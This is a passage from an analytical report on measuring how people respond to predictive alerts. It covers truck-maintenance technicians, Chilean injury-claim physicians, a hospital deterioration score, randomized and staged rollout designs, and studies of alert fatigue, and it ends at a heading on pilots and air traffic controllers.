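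These are averages, and a technician decides about one truck at a time. If a truck has a 22% risk of a breakdown that would cost $5,000, the technician is right to ignore the alert whenever the repair would cost more than $1,100, including the cost of delaying other trucks. If the part is out of stock, the technician can't do the repair at any reasonable price. The tool predicts breakdowns without any information on costs and uses the same cut-off in every workshop. Technicians should therefore repair some trucks that have no alert when they have a free bay and the right part in stock, and leave some alerted trucks alone when the workshop is full.

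The result depends most on the estimated cost of a breakdown, which comes from conversations rather than records. Jim Buell of the roadside-repair company FleetNet America said in FleetOwner's *Study* (2019) that a repair at the roadside costs about four times as much as one in the fleet's own shop. For a manager who looked only at repair bills, the break-even risk would therefore be 25%, and ignoring the average alert would be right. FleetOwner's *Fleet roadside repair challenges revealed* (2020) gives an average of $522 for a mechanical roadside repair, without towing or tires. Those averages include brakes and lights, and a serious engine failure costs more to fix. But they suggest that most of the $5,000 to $10,000 cost of a breakdown is towing, replacement trucks and disruption, which a technician may never see on an invoice.

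### How a model can separate beliefs from costs

A technician who doesn't repair a truck may think that a breakdown is unlikely or that the repair is too expensive. Only the first belief can be a prediction error that a better tool would correct. To tell these reasons apart, Harris and Yellen built a structural model, a set of equations for how technicians decide, and estimated its unknown quantities from the technicians' decisions.

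In its simplest form, the model is the break-even rule with a perceived risk in place of the true one. The technician looks at the truck's data, forms an impression of the risk, and does a repair if

perceived risk > cost of repair / cost of breakdown.

The right-hand side is the cost ratio. The model assumes that a repair prevents any breakdown and that all breakdowns cost the same. In the model, the perceived risk can differ from the true risk for any reason, such as the technician overlooking or misunderstanding a fault code.

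The researchers then use two kinds of data. Fault codes and sensor readings affect how risky a truck looks, but not how busy the workshop is. The number of open work orders affects what a repair costs in delays, but reveals nothing about the engine. Labor and parts can depend on both, so the researchers estimate those costs separately from the maintenance records. Whatever else makes a repair cheap or expensive in a particular week, such as a missing part, goes into a random cost shock that the technician knows about and the researchers don't. The probability of a repair is then

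P(repair) = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ × [perceived risk − cost ratio])),

where the cost ratio now excludes the shock, and a larger θ means that the shocks are smaller.

Suppose two groups of trucks are in the same workshop in the same week, and only the second group has an overheating code. Technicians repair 10% of the first group and 20% of the second, so the code multiplies the odds of a repair by 2.25. Workshop conditions are the same for both groups, so the difference has to come from perceived risk. Given the estimated θ of 25.4 for the period before the tool was introduced, technicians must believe that the code adds about 3.2 percentage points to the risk. If technicians instead repaired identical trucks less often in busy weeks, the difference would have to come from cost.

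Technicians' choices show only the gap between the risk they perceive and the cost ratio. If every perceived risk and every cost ratio were five points higher, technicians would make the same decisions. Harris and Yellen therefore also assume that technicians are right about the average risk across all trucks, and that there is some condition in which they think a truck has no risk.

A repair also affects later weeks, because a truck that gets one today will probably not need another next week. Working this out in full would require a forecast of how more than 2,000 variables develop from week to week, which is not feasible. The researchers assume instead that a repair resets the engine's condition, so that what happens afterwards no longer depends on how bad the readings were before. A truck repaired today and a truck repaired next week end up in the same fresh state. The future benefit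 of repairing today then depends only on how it changes the chance of a repair next week:

future benefit = (1/θ) × (E[log p | no repair today] − E[log p | repair today]),

where p is the probability of a repair next week, E means the average over what might happen by then, and the benefit is a fraction of the cost of a breakdown. If p would certainly be 30% without a repair today and 6% with one, the benefit is log(5)/25.4, or about 6% of the cost of a breakdown. At $5,000 per breakdown, that is about $320, which the technician should set against the cost of repairing today.

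The researchers estimated the model separately for the periods before and after the tool. They kept only the 20 truck variables that best predicted repairs, because they had too few truck-weeks to include every variable.

### What the tool changed

The model estimates technicians' beliefs about risk from their repairs and uses breakdowns only to set the average level of risk, so actual breakdowns can test how accurate those beliefs were. Before the tool, perceived risk predicted breakdowns with an AUC of 0.598, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Afterward, the AUC was 0.704. The breakdown predictor that Harris and Yellen trained reached 0.779, so the technicians closed 59% of the gap between their earlier AUC and the predictor's. The comparison covers only truck-weeks without a repair, because nobody knows whether a repaired truck would have broken down without the repair.

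Some of this improvement may come from sample size, because the earlier beliefs were estimated from about 480 repairs and the later ones from about 1,800. The smaller sample adds more random error to the estimates, which lowers their AUC even if the technicians predicted equally well in both periods. Re-estimating the later beliefs from random samples of about 480 repairs would show how much of the improvement this explains.

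To estimate the value of better beliefs, the researchers simulated three technicians. The first has the beliefs technicians held before they had the tool, the second has the beliefs they held once they had it, and the third knows the true risk, as far as it can be estimated from the data. All three face the repair costs of the earlier period, so differences between them can't come from the pandemic or from more expensive parts. Each simulation covers 500,000 truck-years.

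The technician with the tool spends $240 less per truck per year than the one without it if a breakdown costs $5,000, and $480 less if it costs $10,000. For a fleet of 693 trucks, that is about $166,000 to $333,000 a year, before subtracting the price of the tool. If a breakdown costs $5,000, knowing the true risk would save another $43 per truck per year, so the tool delivers about 85% of the possible savings. It also reduces mistakes, meaning decisions that the technician who knows the true risk would not have made, from 4.3% of truck-weeks to 1.5%.

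The tool can close 85% of the cost gap while closing only 59% of the AUC gap because some errors cost more than others. If the break-even risk is 10%, mistaking a 9% risk for 11% leads to the wrong decision but costs very little, while mistaking a 1% risk for 12% wastes most of the price of a repair. Technicians overestimated a truck's risk by at least ten points in 2.2% of truck-weeks before the tool, and these expensive mistakes almost disappear with it.

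All of the savings therefore come from avoided repairs. Repair costs fall by about $300 per truck per year, while breakdown costs rise by about $60, which is equivalent to one extra breakdown a year for every 83 trucks. The company had bought the tool to find trucks at risk of breaking down, but Harris and Yellen conclude that it was even more useful for identifying trucks at low risk.

The absence of a high-severity alert lowers a truck's estimated risk only from 1.7% to 1.4%, which would hardly change the mind of a technician who already knew the risk. It matters much more to one who sees a harmless fault code and thinks the truck has a 12% chance of breaking down. The absence of an alert may also have changed behavior without changing beliefs. As the researchers note, a technician who fears blame for a breakdown may repair too much, and the lack of an alert provides an excuse if the truck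 fails anyway. In the model, this would look the same as better prediction, because the technician would respond to the truck's data in the same way. Either way, the company saves money, at least as long as trucks without alerts rarely break down.

An earlier version of the study, the third chapter of Harris's doctoral thesis, *Essays in Industrial Organization*, used a neural network to estimate beliefs. In that version, the tool closed 79% of the cost gap, again entirely through lower repair costs. The main finding does not seem to depend on the exact form of the model, although both versions use data from the same fleet.

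The 85% may still be too high, because the simulated technician with the tool seems to predict better than the estimates justify. The simulation represents imperfect beliefs by adding random errors to the log-odds of a breakdown, with a standard deviation of 2.40 before the tool and 0.283 after it. An error of 0.283 changes the odds by a factor of only about 1.3. If the log-odds follow a bell curve, these errors would lower the AUC from 0.779 to about 0.77. Lowering it to 0.704 would take a standard deviation of about 1.1. Unless the published 0.283 is on a different scale, the simulation leaves out many of the mistakes that technicians still made with the tool.

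### What technicians know that the data miss

The model assumes that technicians have no private information about risk. Harris and Yellen defend this by pointing out that their data include every sensor measurement and fault code that technicians can look up, which is far more than most studies of human decisions have. But a technician can also hear a knocking engine, smell burning oil or talk to the driver.

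Drivers even have to put such information in writing. The US federal rule in eCFR's *Driver vehicle inspection report(s)* requires a driver who learns of a defect that could cause a breakdown to list it in a signed report at the end of the day. Before the truck goes out again, the company has to certify that it has fixed the defect or that no repair is necessary. The rule's few exceptions don't cover a large company that delivers goods, so the technicians in this fleet should have received regular written warnings that were not in the study's data.

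When a technician repairs a truck because of a driver's report, the repair counts in the model as the result of an unusually low cost. The cost estimates suggest that this could be common. The average cost ratio was 0.091 before the tool and 0.115 after it, with standard deviations of 0.072 and 0.102. If the ratios follow the model's bell-shaped distribution, they were below zero in about 9% of truck-weeks before the tool and 11% after it. In those weeks, a technician would do a repair even with no risk of a breakdown. Technicians did repairs in 10.8% and 10.5% of truck-weeks, so under the model most repairs were due to circumstances that the researchers could not observe. Some of those repairs may really have been cheap, for instance because the truck was already in the workshop, while others may have been responses to a noise or a complaint.

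These unobserved circumstances also account for the unchanged repair rate. Higher average costs should have made repairs rarer, and so should a tool that prevents unnecessary ones. In the model, the wider spread of costs offsets both effects by creating more weeks in which a repair is almost free. The model would also show a wider spread if technicians began to act more often on information outside the data.

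If technicians' private information, such as drivers' reports, stayed equally important after the tool was introduced, it would do limited damage to the comparison, because technicians would know more than the model accounts for in both periods. The 85% would be too high, since the true risk in the simulation includes only what the data can reveal, and a technician who also made perfect use of drivers' reports could save more. A change in how technicians used such information is more serious. If they relied on drivers' reports before the tool and paid less attention to them once they had alerts, their decisions would follow the truck's data more closely. Their estimated beliefs would then improve, even if they had given up good information to follow the alerts.

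The researchers could check part of this by leaving out repairs that began with a driver's complaint and seeing whether the estimated beliefs still improve. They could identify those repairs from the company's maintenance records, which list a reason for every repair. The complaints are harder to recover because the federal rule requires companies to keep the reports for only three months.

Because the models exclude same-week sensor readings, they also leave out information that technicians had. A technician who reacted on Wednesday to Tuesday's engine temperature therefore appears to have acted for no reason. This could make technicians without the tool look worse than they were, because they had only the raw readings to go by.

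### If technicians misjudge the average risk

The assumption that beliefs are right on average is convenient but hard to defend for the period before the tool. Technicians who had seen many breakdowns might have overestimated how common they were. If the average perceived risk was really 3% instead of 1.5%, and the lowest was still zero, every perceived risk in the simple version of the model would double, and so would every cost ratio. A technician who appears in the model to be well-informed and to face cheap repairs might actually be too worried and face expensive ones.

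The savings depend on this assumption, but the AUCs don't, because doubling every perceived risk leaves the order of the trucks unchanged. If the tool corrected a general tendency to exaggerate risk, the simulation leaves out that benefit, because the assumption rules out any such tendency.

The savings also depend on how well repairs work. If a repair prevents only 60% of breakdowns and technicians know this, the model's cost ratio is the cost of a repair divided by 60% of the cost of a breakdown. In the simple version, everything at stake in the decision shrinks in the same proportion, so the saving falls from $240 to about $144 per truck per year.

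Workshop congestion must also be unrelated to risk. A workshop with many open work orders may have postponed repairs for weeks, leaving its trucks in worse condition than their data suggest. A technician who knows this will worry more about those trucks, but the model can represent that worry only as a lower cost.

Even if all these assumptions hold, the change in beliefs comes from comparing two periods, as the response effect does. It may therefore partly reflect experience that technicians would have gained without the tool.

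### What an ignored alert cost

The simulation results don't include the number of ignored alerts that were mistakes, but they do put an upper limit on the money lost by ignoring alerts. High-severity alerts occurred in about 2.6% of truck-weeks, and technicians ignored about 0.86 of them per truck per year. If a breakdown costs $5,000, all the mistakes technicians still make with the tool cost a total of $43 per truck per year. Even if all of those mistakes were ignored alerts, the average loss was only about $50 per ignored alert.

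The earlier break-even calculation gives a much larger figure. With a 22% risk and an average repair cost of $750, ignoring an alert loses about $350, or roughly $300 per truck per year. Technicians probably ignored alerts mostly when repairs were unusually expensive, which would bring the two figures closer. But by the model's estimates, a repair costs more than 22% of what a breakdown costs in only about 13% of truck-weeks. If every alert carried a 22% risk, high repair costs alone couldn't justify ignoring 63% of them. If a few of the ignored trucks were very likely to break down and the rest were fairly unlikely to, most of the decisions to ignore alerts were right and a few were expensive errors.

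The simulation may also set the true risk too low, because it takes that risk from a predictor trained on actual breakdowns. If the training data included weeks in which a repair prevented a breakdown, the predictor underestimates the risk for trucks that technicians usually repair. Ignoring an alert on such a truck would then look more sensible than it was. Daily records could help by showing how often trucks broke down in the days after an alert that nobody acted on, excluding alerts set off by a breakdown.

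## Other ways to measure the response: staged rollouts, thresholds and random assignment

The truck study had to compare two periods because the company gave the whole fleet the tool at once. The response is easier to measure when some cases get alerts and others don't during the same period. An organization can introduce alerts at some sites before others, or hide a random share of the alerts. Even where everyone has the software, cases just below the alert threshold can serve as a comparison for those just above it.

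### Clinics that got the alerts first

The Asociación Chilena de Seguridad (ACHS) insures about 2.6 million Chilean workers against accidents at work. Physicians in its 82 clinics decide whether an injury is work-related, in which case the insurer pays for treatment and lost wages. In 2019 ACHS added a pop-up message to the physicians' software, warning that a case was probably ineligible when a physician entered a diagnosis that ACHS physicians had seldom covered. Eligibility also depends on how the accident happened and on the patient's job and earlier health problems, so physicians often had relevant information that the alert did not take into account.

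ACHS switched the message on in 25 randomly chosen clinics on November 8, 2019, and in the rest on February 17, 2020. In *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Experts*, Alé-Chilet, Atal and colleagues (2022) compared the two groups in the months between. Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the waiting clinics from the change in the early ones. It works if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the message. They also used diagnoses that never triggered the message as a comparison.

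In the early clinics, coverage of alert diagnoses fell by 3.9 percentage points relative to other diagnoses, from an average of 35% (95% confidence interval about 0.4 to 7.4 points). Part of this gap came from a 1.1-point rise in coverage of the other diagnoses, which could easily be chance. Compared only with the same diagnoses in the waiting clinics, coverage of alert diagnoses fell by 2.8 points. The 3.9-point estimate is right if something raised coverage of every diagnosis in the early clinics, but the 2.8-point estimate is right if the rise was limited to the other diagnoses, for example because physicians took the absence of a message as a sign that a case was eligible.

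ACHS also has an unusual check on decision quality. A committee of the clinic's head physician, its administrative manager and an assistant reviews the physicians' decisions the next day and can overturn them, as it did in about 3% of visits. The message cut reversals for the diagnoses it covered by 1.9 percentage points relative to other diagnoses, the 63% reduction that the researchers report. But reversals for the other diagnoses rose by 0.9 points, so the fall relative to the waiting clinics was only about one point, or a third.

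Fewer reversals don't necessarily mean better decisions. The committee mostly overturns approvals and very rarely refusals, so a physician who wrongly refuses more claims will also have fewer decisions overturned. But refusing covered claims at random would have lowered reversals by only about 0.3 points, and the actual fall was four to six times as large. Taken at face value, the estimates imply that if physicians had approved the claims they newly refused, the committee would have overturned between a third and a half of those approvals. It would have let the rest stand, although some may have been errors it had no time to review.

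Trends in the early and waiting clinics did not differ before the message. The researchers also repeated the analysis with false start dates, randomly chosen clinics and randomly chosen diagnoses, and found no significant effects. These placebo checks are weak evidence about coverage because they used all diagnoses, including those that physicians almost always or almost never cover. In that larger sample, even the actual message had an estimated effect on coverage of only 2.0 points, which was not significant. The effect on reversals, 1.6 points in the same sample, is better supported.

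### When a rollout has several waves

All the early Chilean clinics started on the same day, and the main analysis ended when the others joined, so the comparison clinics had no alerts during the period analyzed. Many other rollouts have several waves, and researchers often analyze these with two-way fixed effects, a regression with one term for each site, one for each period, and a single coefficient for having alerts. The estimated effect can be badly wrong if the true effect changes over time.

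Suppose that alerts raise the repair rate by 10 points in a workshop's first month with them and by 20 points in its second, because technicians learn to trust them. One workshop starts in month 2 and another in month 3, and nothing else changes:

| Rise in repair rate (points) | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early workshop | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Late workshop | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The true effect is never below 10 points, but the regression estimates 5 because it averages two comparisons. From month 1 to month 2, the early workshop gains 10 points on the late one, which is correct. From month 2 to month 3, the late workshop gets its alerts and gains 10 points, but the early workshop also gains 10, so this comparison gives an effect of zero. If the early workshop's effect had grown to 30 points by month 3 instead of 20, the overall estimate would be zero.

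Newer estimators avoid the mistake of using a workshop that already has alerts as the comparison group. The method in *Two-stage differences in differences*, for instance, estimates the site and period terms only from data without alerts, subtracts them, and averages what is left. In the example, such a method would give an estimate of 10 points for month 2 but no estimate for month 3, because every workshop has alerts by then. An organization that wants to measure long-run effects therefore has to keep some sites without alerts until the end.

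Effects that differ between sites but stay constant over time are a smaller problem. The regression still averages the sites' true effects, but its weights depend partly on when each site started receiving alerts, so the result may not describe the average site. The newer methods let the researcher choose the weights, but they still require that outcomes at sites with and without alerts would have changed in parallel if no site had received alerts.

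### Patients just above and just below the threshold

A patient with a risk score of 65.1 is hardly sicker than one with 64.9, but if the threshold is 65, only the first sets off an alert. In a regression discontinuity design, the researcher uses this by fitting one line to the outcomes of patients just below the threshold and another to those just above. The gap between the lines at the threshold is the estimated effect of the alert.

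At Stanford Hospital, a predictor called the Epic Deterioration Index scores patients from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. In 2021, four general medical units began alerting a patient's nurse and physician when the score reached 65, with instructions to meet and go through a checklist. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 963 patients whose highest score was within 7 points of the threshold. At the threshold, the share who had a rapid-response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiopulmonary arrest fell by 10.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.8 to 20.1. The share who died in hospital fell by 0.4 points, with an interval from a fall of 6.4 to a rise of 5.6.

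The hospital had also calculated scores that it never showed to the patients' clinicians. These patients showed no significant gap at the threshold of 65 (a rise of 2.7 points, with an interval from −3.7 to 9.1), which supports the result. But the main estimate is only just statistically significant, and it is no longer significant when the researchers include patients whose scores are more than 9 points from the threshold. Calls and transfers also depend on staff decisions, so fewer of them could mean that fewer patients got worse, or that the meetings replaced some of the calls.

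The design assumes that patients on the two sides of the threshold are otherwise alike. Cattaneo and Titiunik (2026), in *Regression Discontinuity Approaches to Evaluate Threshold-Guided Interventions in Observational Studies*, warn that this assumption can fail if clinicians influence the score or its timing. The estimate is also hard to interpret if another part of care changes at the same threshold. At Stanford, patients' age, their other illnesses and the number of patients did not change abruptly at the threshold of 65.

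Gallo and colleagues used each patient's highest score, but the score updates every 15 minutes, and an alert can affect later scores. A patient who would have reached 75 may peak at 66 because staff intervened. That patient then counts as a borderline case despite being sicker than those just below the threshold, which makes the alert look less effective. The researchers acknowledged this problem but found little delay between the first score of 65 or more and the highest one.

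In *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, Hait (2026) works out how large the error can be. If alerts only ever lower later scores, extra patients pile up just above the threshold. For a yes-or-no outcome, the error is at most the extra patients' share of all patients just above the threshold. The error is harder to detect if alerts lower some patients' scores and raise others', perhaps because closer monitoring records worse readings. The patient counts may look smooth even though the estimate is wrong. In one example, alerts reduce risk by 4 points, but the estimate shows a 1-point increase.

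That example is extreme, because an alert moves the later score by half the scale. By the same formula, a shift of an eighth of the scale causes an error of about 0.3 points instead of 5. Hait does not reassess the Stanford result. If researchers have each patient's first score, they can use it instead of the highest score, provided early and late alerts work equally well.

A threshold comparison covers only borderline cases. People may respond less to those than to severe ones, so the result can't be applied to all alerts. The result is more useful for deciding whether to move the threshold slightly, but moving it also changes how many alerts people get. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025), by Raji and Liu, simulates judges who become less responsive when they receive too many positive recommendations, so the measured effect on their decisions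 depends on the threshold.

### Hiding alerts at random

The most direct way to measure the response is to run the predictor on every case, record every alert, and show people only a random share of the alerts. Running a predictor without showing its output is called silent running. The hidden alerts make it possible to measure how often people act without seeing an alert, which Harris and Yellen had to estimate from imputed alerts. The response effect is the action rate after shown alerts minus the rate after hidden ones.

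The trucking company could have run this experiment fairly quickly. If technicians repair 37% of trucks after a shown alert and 19% after a hidden one, the company would need about 190 alerts, half of them hidden, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Its 693 trucks generate that many high-severity alerts in about ten weeks. Hiding 95 alerts would cause about four extra breakdowns, assuming that an unrepaired truck with an alert has a 22% risk of breaking down and that every repair works.

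Measuring the effect on breakdowns would take much longer. Under the same assumptions, showing the alerts only lowers the breakdown rate from about 18% to 14%. Detecting that difference would require about 2,700 alerts, or nearly three years of data.

Recording predictions without showing them also lets researchers study cases on which nobody acted. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in child protection, where social workers decide which children to investigate. Only some workers saw the children's risk scores, but the researchers had scores for children in both groups. They could therefore identify children with a score of 20 whom workers without the scores did not investigate. Later harm among these children was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. The researchers also considered whether workers who did see the scores should have investigated more of the highest-scoring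 children, and found no significant benefit.

### Whether to randomize cases, workers or sites

A nurse who has seen 500 alerts may respond differently from one who is seeing the first. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, separate four effects of a decision aid on a given day:

| Effect | Workers who | Compared with workers who |
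|---|---|---|
| Global | have had the aid all along | have never had it |
| Immediate | get it for the first time today | have never had it |
| Habituation | have had it all along | get it for the first time today |
| Skilling | had it until now but lose it today | have never had it |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. If an aid improves decisions by 10 points at first and by 2 points a year later, and nothing else has changed, the immediate effect is 10 and the habituation effect is −8. These figures don't show whether people have started to ignore the aid or to trust it too much. A negative skilling effect means that people who lose the aid make worse decisions than if they had never had it.

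A trial that randomizes cases shows each worker some alerts and hides others. It measures the response under partial exposure, which may differ from the response after a full rollout. Wang and Baiocchi calculate the error in a simple model where people agree with the aid more often the more they have used it. In a long trial, the measured effect on the share of correct decisions differs from the global effect by

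−(1 − p) × (2m − 1) × s,

where p is the share of cases with the aid, m is the share of its recommendations that are correct, and s is how much full exposure raises agreement. If p is 50%, m is 80% and s is 20 points, the trial understates the global effect by 6 points, because workers have formed only half the habit. In a similar model of alert fatigue, where each wrong recommendation makes people less responsive, the trial overstates the effect. With the same numbers and a 20-point loss in place of the gain, the error is 1.2 points.

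Hiding half of the alerts also means that a truck without an alert is less likely to be safe than it would be if the software showed every alert. A sensible technician who knows this will rely less on the absence of an alert, so the trial can't show how much technicians would rely on it after a full rollout.

Randomizing workers, so that some always have the aid and others never do, measures the global effect directly but cannot split it into its parts. To do that, Wang and Baiocchi propose adding workers who start using the aid at different times and others who stop at different times. In their simulations of growing agreement, the design estimated the average global effect more accurately than randomizing cases only when there were at least 175 workers if s was 20 points, or about 3,700 if s was 5 points. Of the 274 randomized trials they reviewed, only 51 dealt with changes in behavior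 over repeated use.

Even randomizing workers fails if colleagues influence each other or compete for the same intensive-care beds. Researchers then have to randomize whole sites, as ACHS did with its clinics. Alé-Chilet and colleagues also dropped 134 physicians who had worked in both treatment and control clinics. An organization usually has far fewer sites than workers or cases, so randomizing sites gives less precise estimates.

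### The effect of offering advice and the effect of following it

Rollouts and trials of this kind measure what happens when people receive alerts, including alerts that they ignore. A manager may also want to know what following an alert achieves. Comparing followed with ignored alerts won't answer this, because technicians choose which trucks to repair and probably choose the worst ones. An instrumental-variable analysis instead uses a source of variation that people don't control, such as random assignment:

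effect of following = effect of offering on the outcome / effect of offering on the action.

Suppose that showing an alert raises the repair rate by 18 percentage points and lowers the breakdown rate by 4 points. Then 4/18, or about 22%, of the additional repairs prevented a breakdown. For every 100 trucks with an alert, this figure applies only to the 18 or so that technicians repaired because of it, not to the 19 they would have repaired anyway or the 63 they left alone.

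The calculation assumes that the alert affects breakdowns only through repairs. If a technician who gets an alert also tells the driver to drive more gently, the formula wrongly counts the benefit of gentler driving as an effect of the repairs. The calculation also assumes that an alert never leads a technician to skip a repair they would otherwise have done.

A medicine-allocation system in Sierra Leone illustrates the method, although it recommends quantities instead of sending alerts. The country provides free medicines to pregnant women and young children, but some health facilities run out while others have too much. The system predicts demand and recommends how much each facility should get, and planners can override it. In 2023, the government first used it in 5 of 16 districts, chosen at random. *Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning* (Chung,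 Bayoh and colleagues, 2026) found that patients in those districts received 19% more of the allocated products than they would have without the system.

They made this estimate with synthetic difference-in-differences. This method weights the comparison facilities so that their average history matches that of the treated facilities. It also weights the periods before the rollout so that the comparison facilities' average consumption in those periods matches their consumption afterwards. It can therefore be used when the groups were on different trends before the rollout, unlike ordinary difference-in-differences.

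Planners mostly followed the recommendations. On a scale where 1 means following them exactly, assignment to the system raised compliance by 0.887. Dividing the 19% gain from offering the system by 0.887 should give the gain from following it, about 21%, but Chung and colleagues report 37%.

Most of the gap between the 19% for offering and the 37% for following comes from how the researchers converted their estimates into percentages. In standard deviations, the two are almost identical, at 0.116 for offering and 0.115 for following. The 19% is the average gain divided by average consumption. The 37% is the average of the percentage gains for each product, so products with low and erratic use count heavily. Based on the published consumption figures, a gain of 0.115 standard deviations is 13% for 500 mg paracetamol tablets but about 110% for salbutamol inhalers. The 37% is therefore not evidence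 that planners lost much by overriding the system.

Both estimates depend on only five treated districts. These districts also received whatever stock remained after the government supplied the other eleven. Chung and colleagues say that the government fixed the amounts beforehand, but if the remainder was unusually large, consumption would have risen even without better allocation.

The method fails when hardly anyone follows the advice. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a large pilot in which randomly chosen caseworkers got a tool that recommended programs for job seekers. The caseworkers largely ignored it. Such a trial can show that offering the tool achieves little, but it can't show whether the recommendations were good, because the formula divides by a number close to zero.

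Partial compliance also makes estimates less precise. Cattaneo and Titiunik give an example from emergency care, where guidelines recommended a scan with contrast dye for patients above a blood-test threshold. The estimated effect of crossing the threshold on later kidney function was −0.1 units, with an interval from −1.2 to 1.1. For patients who got the scan because they crossed the threshold, the estimate was −0.4, with an interval almost four times as wide, from −4.9 to 4.0.

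### What each design can show

None of these designs can show whether a particular decision was right, because nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. To judge decisions, researchers need a separate standard, such as the ACHS committee's review, or data on what happened to cases that people left alone.

| Design | Response | Decision quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged rollout | Effect of introducing alerts at a site, including changes in behavior when no alert sounds | Only with a separate standard | Average effect, if enough sites wait long enough |
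| Threshold comparison | Effect of borderline alerts only | Only with a separate standard, and only for borderline cases | Effect on borderline cases, often imprecise |
| Random hiding of alerts, case by case | Response effect under partial exposure | Also shows the fate of high-risk cases that people left alone without an alert | Average effect under partial exposure; rare events need large samples |
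| Random assignment of workers or sites | Effect of full use, including habit and reliance | As above, if the predictor runs silently in the comparison group | Average effect of full use; needs many workers or sites |
| Instrumental variables | Measures how far the offer changes behavior, as a first step | Cannot identify individual mistakes | Effect of following advice, for cases where the offer changed the action |

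## False alarms, alert volume and fatigue

The truck technicians seem to respond more to a few fairly precise alerts than to the hundreds of mostly false fault codes they get every day. But comparing repairs before and after the alerts arrived doesn't show whether this is because the alerts are more precise or because there are fewer of them.

Alert fatigue is a drop in responsiveness caused by many, repeated or uninformative alerts. Studies often fail to distinguish it from other reasons for ignoring an alert. Someone who ignores an alert may be tired of such alerts, too busy to deal with this one, or correct in judging it false. An organization needs to know the reason to choose a remedy. For example, making a familiar alert look new won't help if people ignore it because it is usually wrong.

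### Four explanations for a falling response

Rational discounting means ignoring alerts because their precision is below the break-even risk. People with no other evidence should ignore every alert if precision is below that level and respond to every alert if it is above. People with other evidence should ignore more of the false alerts than of the true ones.

Probability matching means responding to about the same share of alerts as are true. If 75% of alerts are true, a person who matches responds to 75% of them. For a person who can't tell which ones are true, this is a mistake. If q is the precision, matching leads to the right decision in a share

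q × q + (1 − q) × (1 − q)

of cases. For a q of 75%, that is 62.5%, whereas responding to every alert is right 75% of the time. Matching can cost much more when missed events are expensive. Suppose a response costs $1, a missed event costs $10, and 25% of alerts are true. For every 100 alerts, responding to all of them costs $100, matching costs about $213, and ignoring them all costs $250.

Overload occurs when alerts, alone or combined with other work, arrive faster than a person can handle them. It depends on volume and timing, so 200 alerts in ten minutes can overload an operator even if all of them are true.

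Desensitization means that people react less to an alert the more often they have seen it, even if its precision and the number of alerts per day stay the same.

| Explanation | Response falls when | Alerts that people ignore | What should restore the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational discounting | Precision drops below the break-even risk | Mostly false ones if people have other evidence, otherwise all of them | Higher precision |
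| Probability matching | Precision drops, by any amount | True and false ones alike | Higher precision |
| Overload | More alerts or other tasks arrive at once | True and false ones alike, mostly at busy times | Fewer alerts or more time, with immediate effect |
| Desensitization | People have seen the alert many times | True and false ones alike, increasingly over time | A pause, or an alert that looks new |

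These explanations are hard to tell apart in ordinary records. Lowering an alert threshold usually raises volume and lowers precision, so a weaker response afterward could equally be due to rational discounting, matching or overload. A decline over time may reflect learning about the alert's precision rather than desensitization. A nurse who expects a new alert to be right half the time will respond less after learning that it is right 5% of the time. That decline should stop once the nurse knows the precision, and it shouldn't happen if the alert is as precise as the nurse expected.

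An experiment can separate the explanations by changing precision, volume and past exposure one at a time. In field data, the most useful measure is how people respond to alerts that turn out to be true. People who discount alerts rationally and have good evidence of their own will still respond to most of the true ones.

### Cry-wolf effects in the laboratory

False alarms can make people respond to later alerts more slowly or not at all, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Breznitz used the phrase as the title of a 1983 book on the psychology of false alarms, and several laboratory experiments have found the effect. *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) found that most responses were quick when at least 39% of the warnings were true, but that responses were clearly slower when only 25% were.

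Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alerts, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of alerts they expected to be true, while about 10% responded to all alerts or to none.

Matching may be less common than this suggests. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, ran four experiments with 256 participants in total and examined individual behavior as well as averages. In the first, 56 students operated a simulated chemical plant. They did mental arithmetic to order supplies while an automatic detector tested containers of the finished product and raised an alert if the quality seemed poor. The students could send a container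 back or let it pass, but they couldn't check whether the alert was right. The share of true alerts was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, depending on the group. The students practiced with feedback on 100 containers and then saw the detector's error rates, so they knew how often their alerts were true.

The average response rate rose with precision, from 16% of alerts in the group whose alerts were right 10% of the time to almost all of them in the 70% and 90% groups. In the groups with less precise alerts, students used different strategies, although the averages looked as if students had matched their response rate to the alerts' precision. Of the 35 students whose alerts were right at most half the time, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, 3 responded to nearly all, and 16 responded to some and ignored others.

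Rational discounting explains more of this than the averages suggest. Students gained two points for a correct decision and lost two for a wrong one, so responding raised their expected score only when the risk was above 50%. Those who ignored nearly all their alerts were therefore making the better choice for their score. Seven of the 16 students with a mixed strategy were in the 50% group, where responding and not responding earned the same on average. The other nine did lose points by mixing. Those in the 30% group responded to 47% of alerts, which would make about 51% of their decisions correct if they picked the alerts at random, compared with 70% if they had ignored every alert. Manzey and colleagues suspect that these students were reluctant to ignore all alerts and compromised by responding to some. Ignoring alerts also left more time for other work, and students with the less precise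 alerts completed more supply orders.

In the second experiment, students could check an alert against other data, but this took time away from the supply task. The cry-wolf effect was then much smaller. It stayed small when the researchers made checking more laborious, but the result depended on how much other work the students had. Mechanics, nurses and air traffic controllers can usually check an alert before they act, so experiments that don't allow checking probably exaggerate how readily people ignore imprecise alerts. But someone with too much other work may have to respond to an alert or ignore it without checking.

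### Pilots and air traffic controllers

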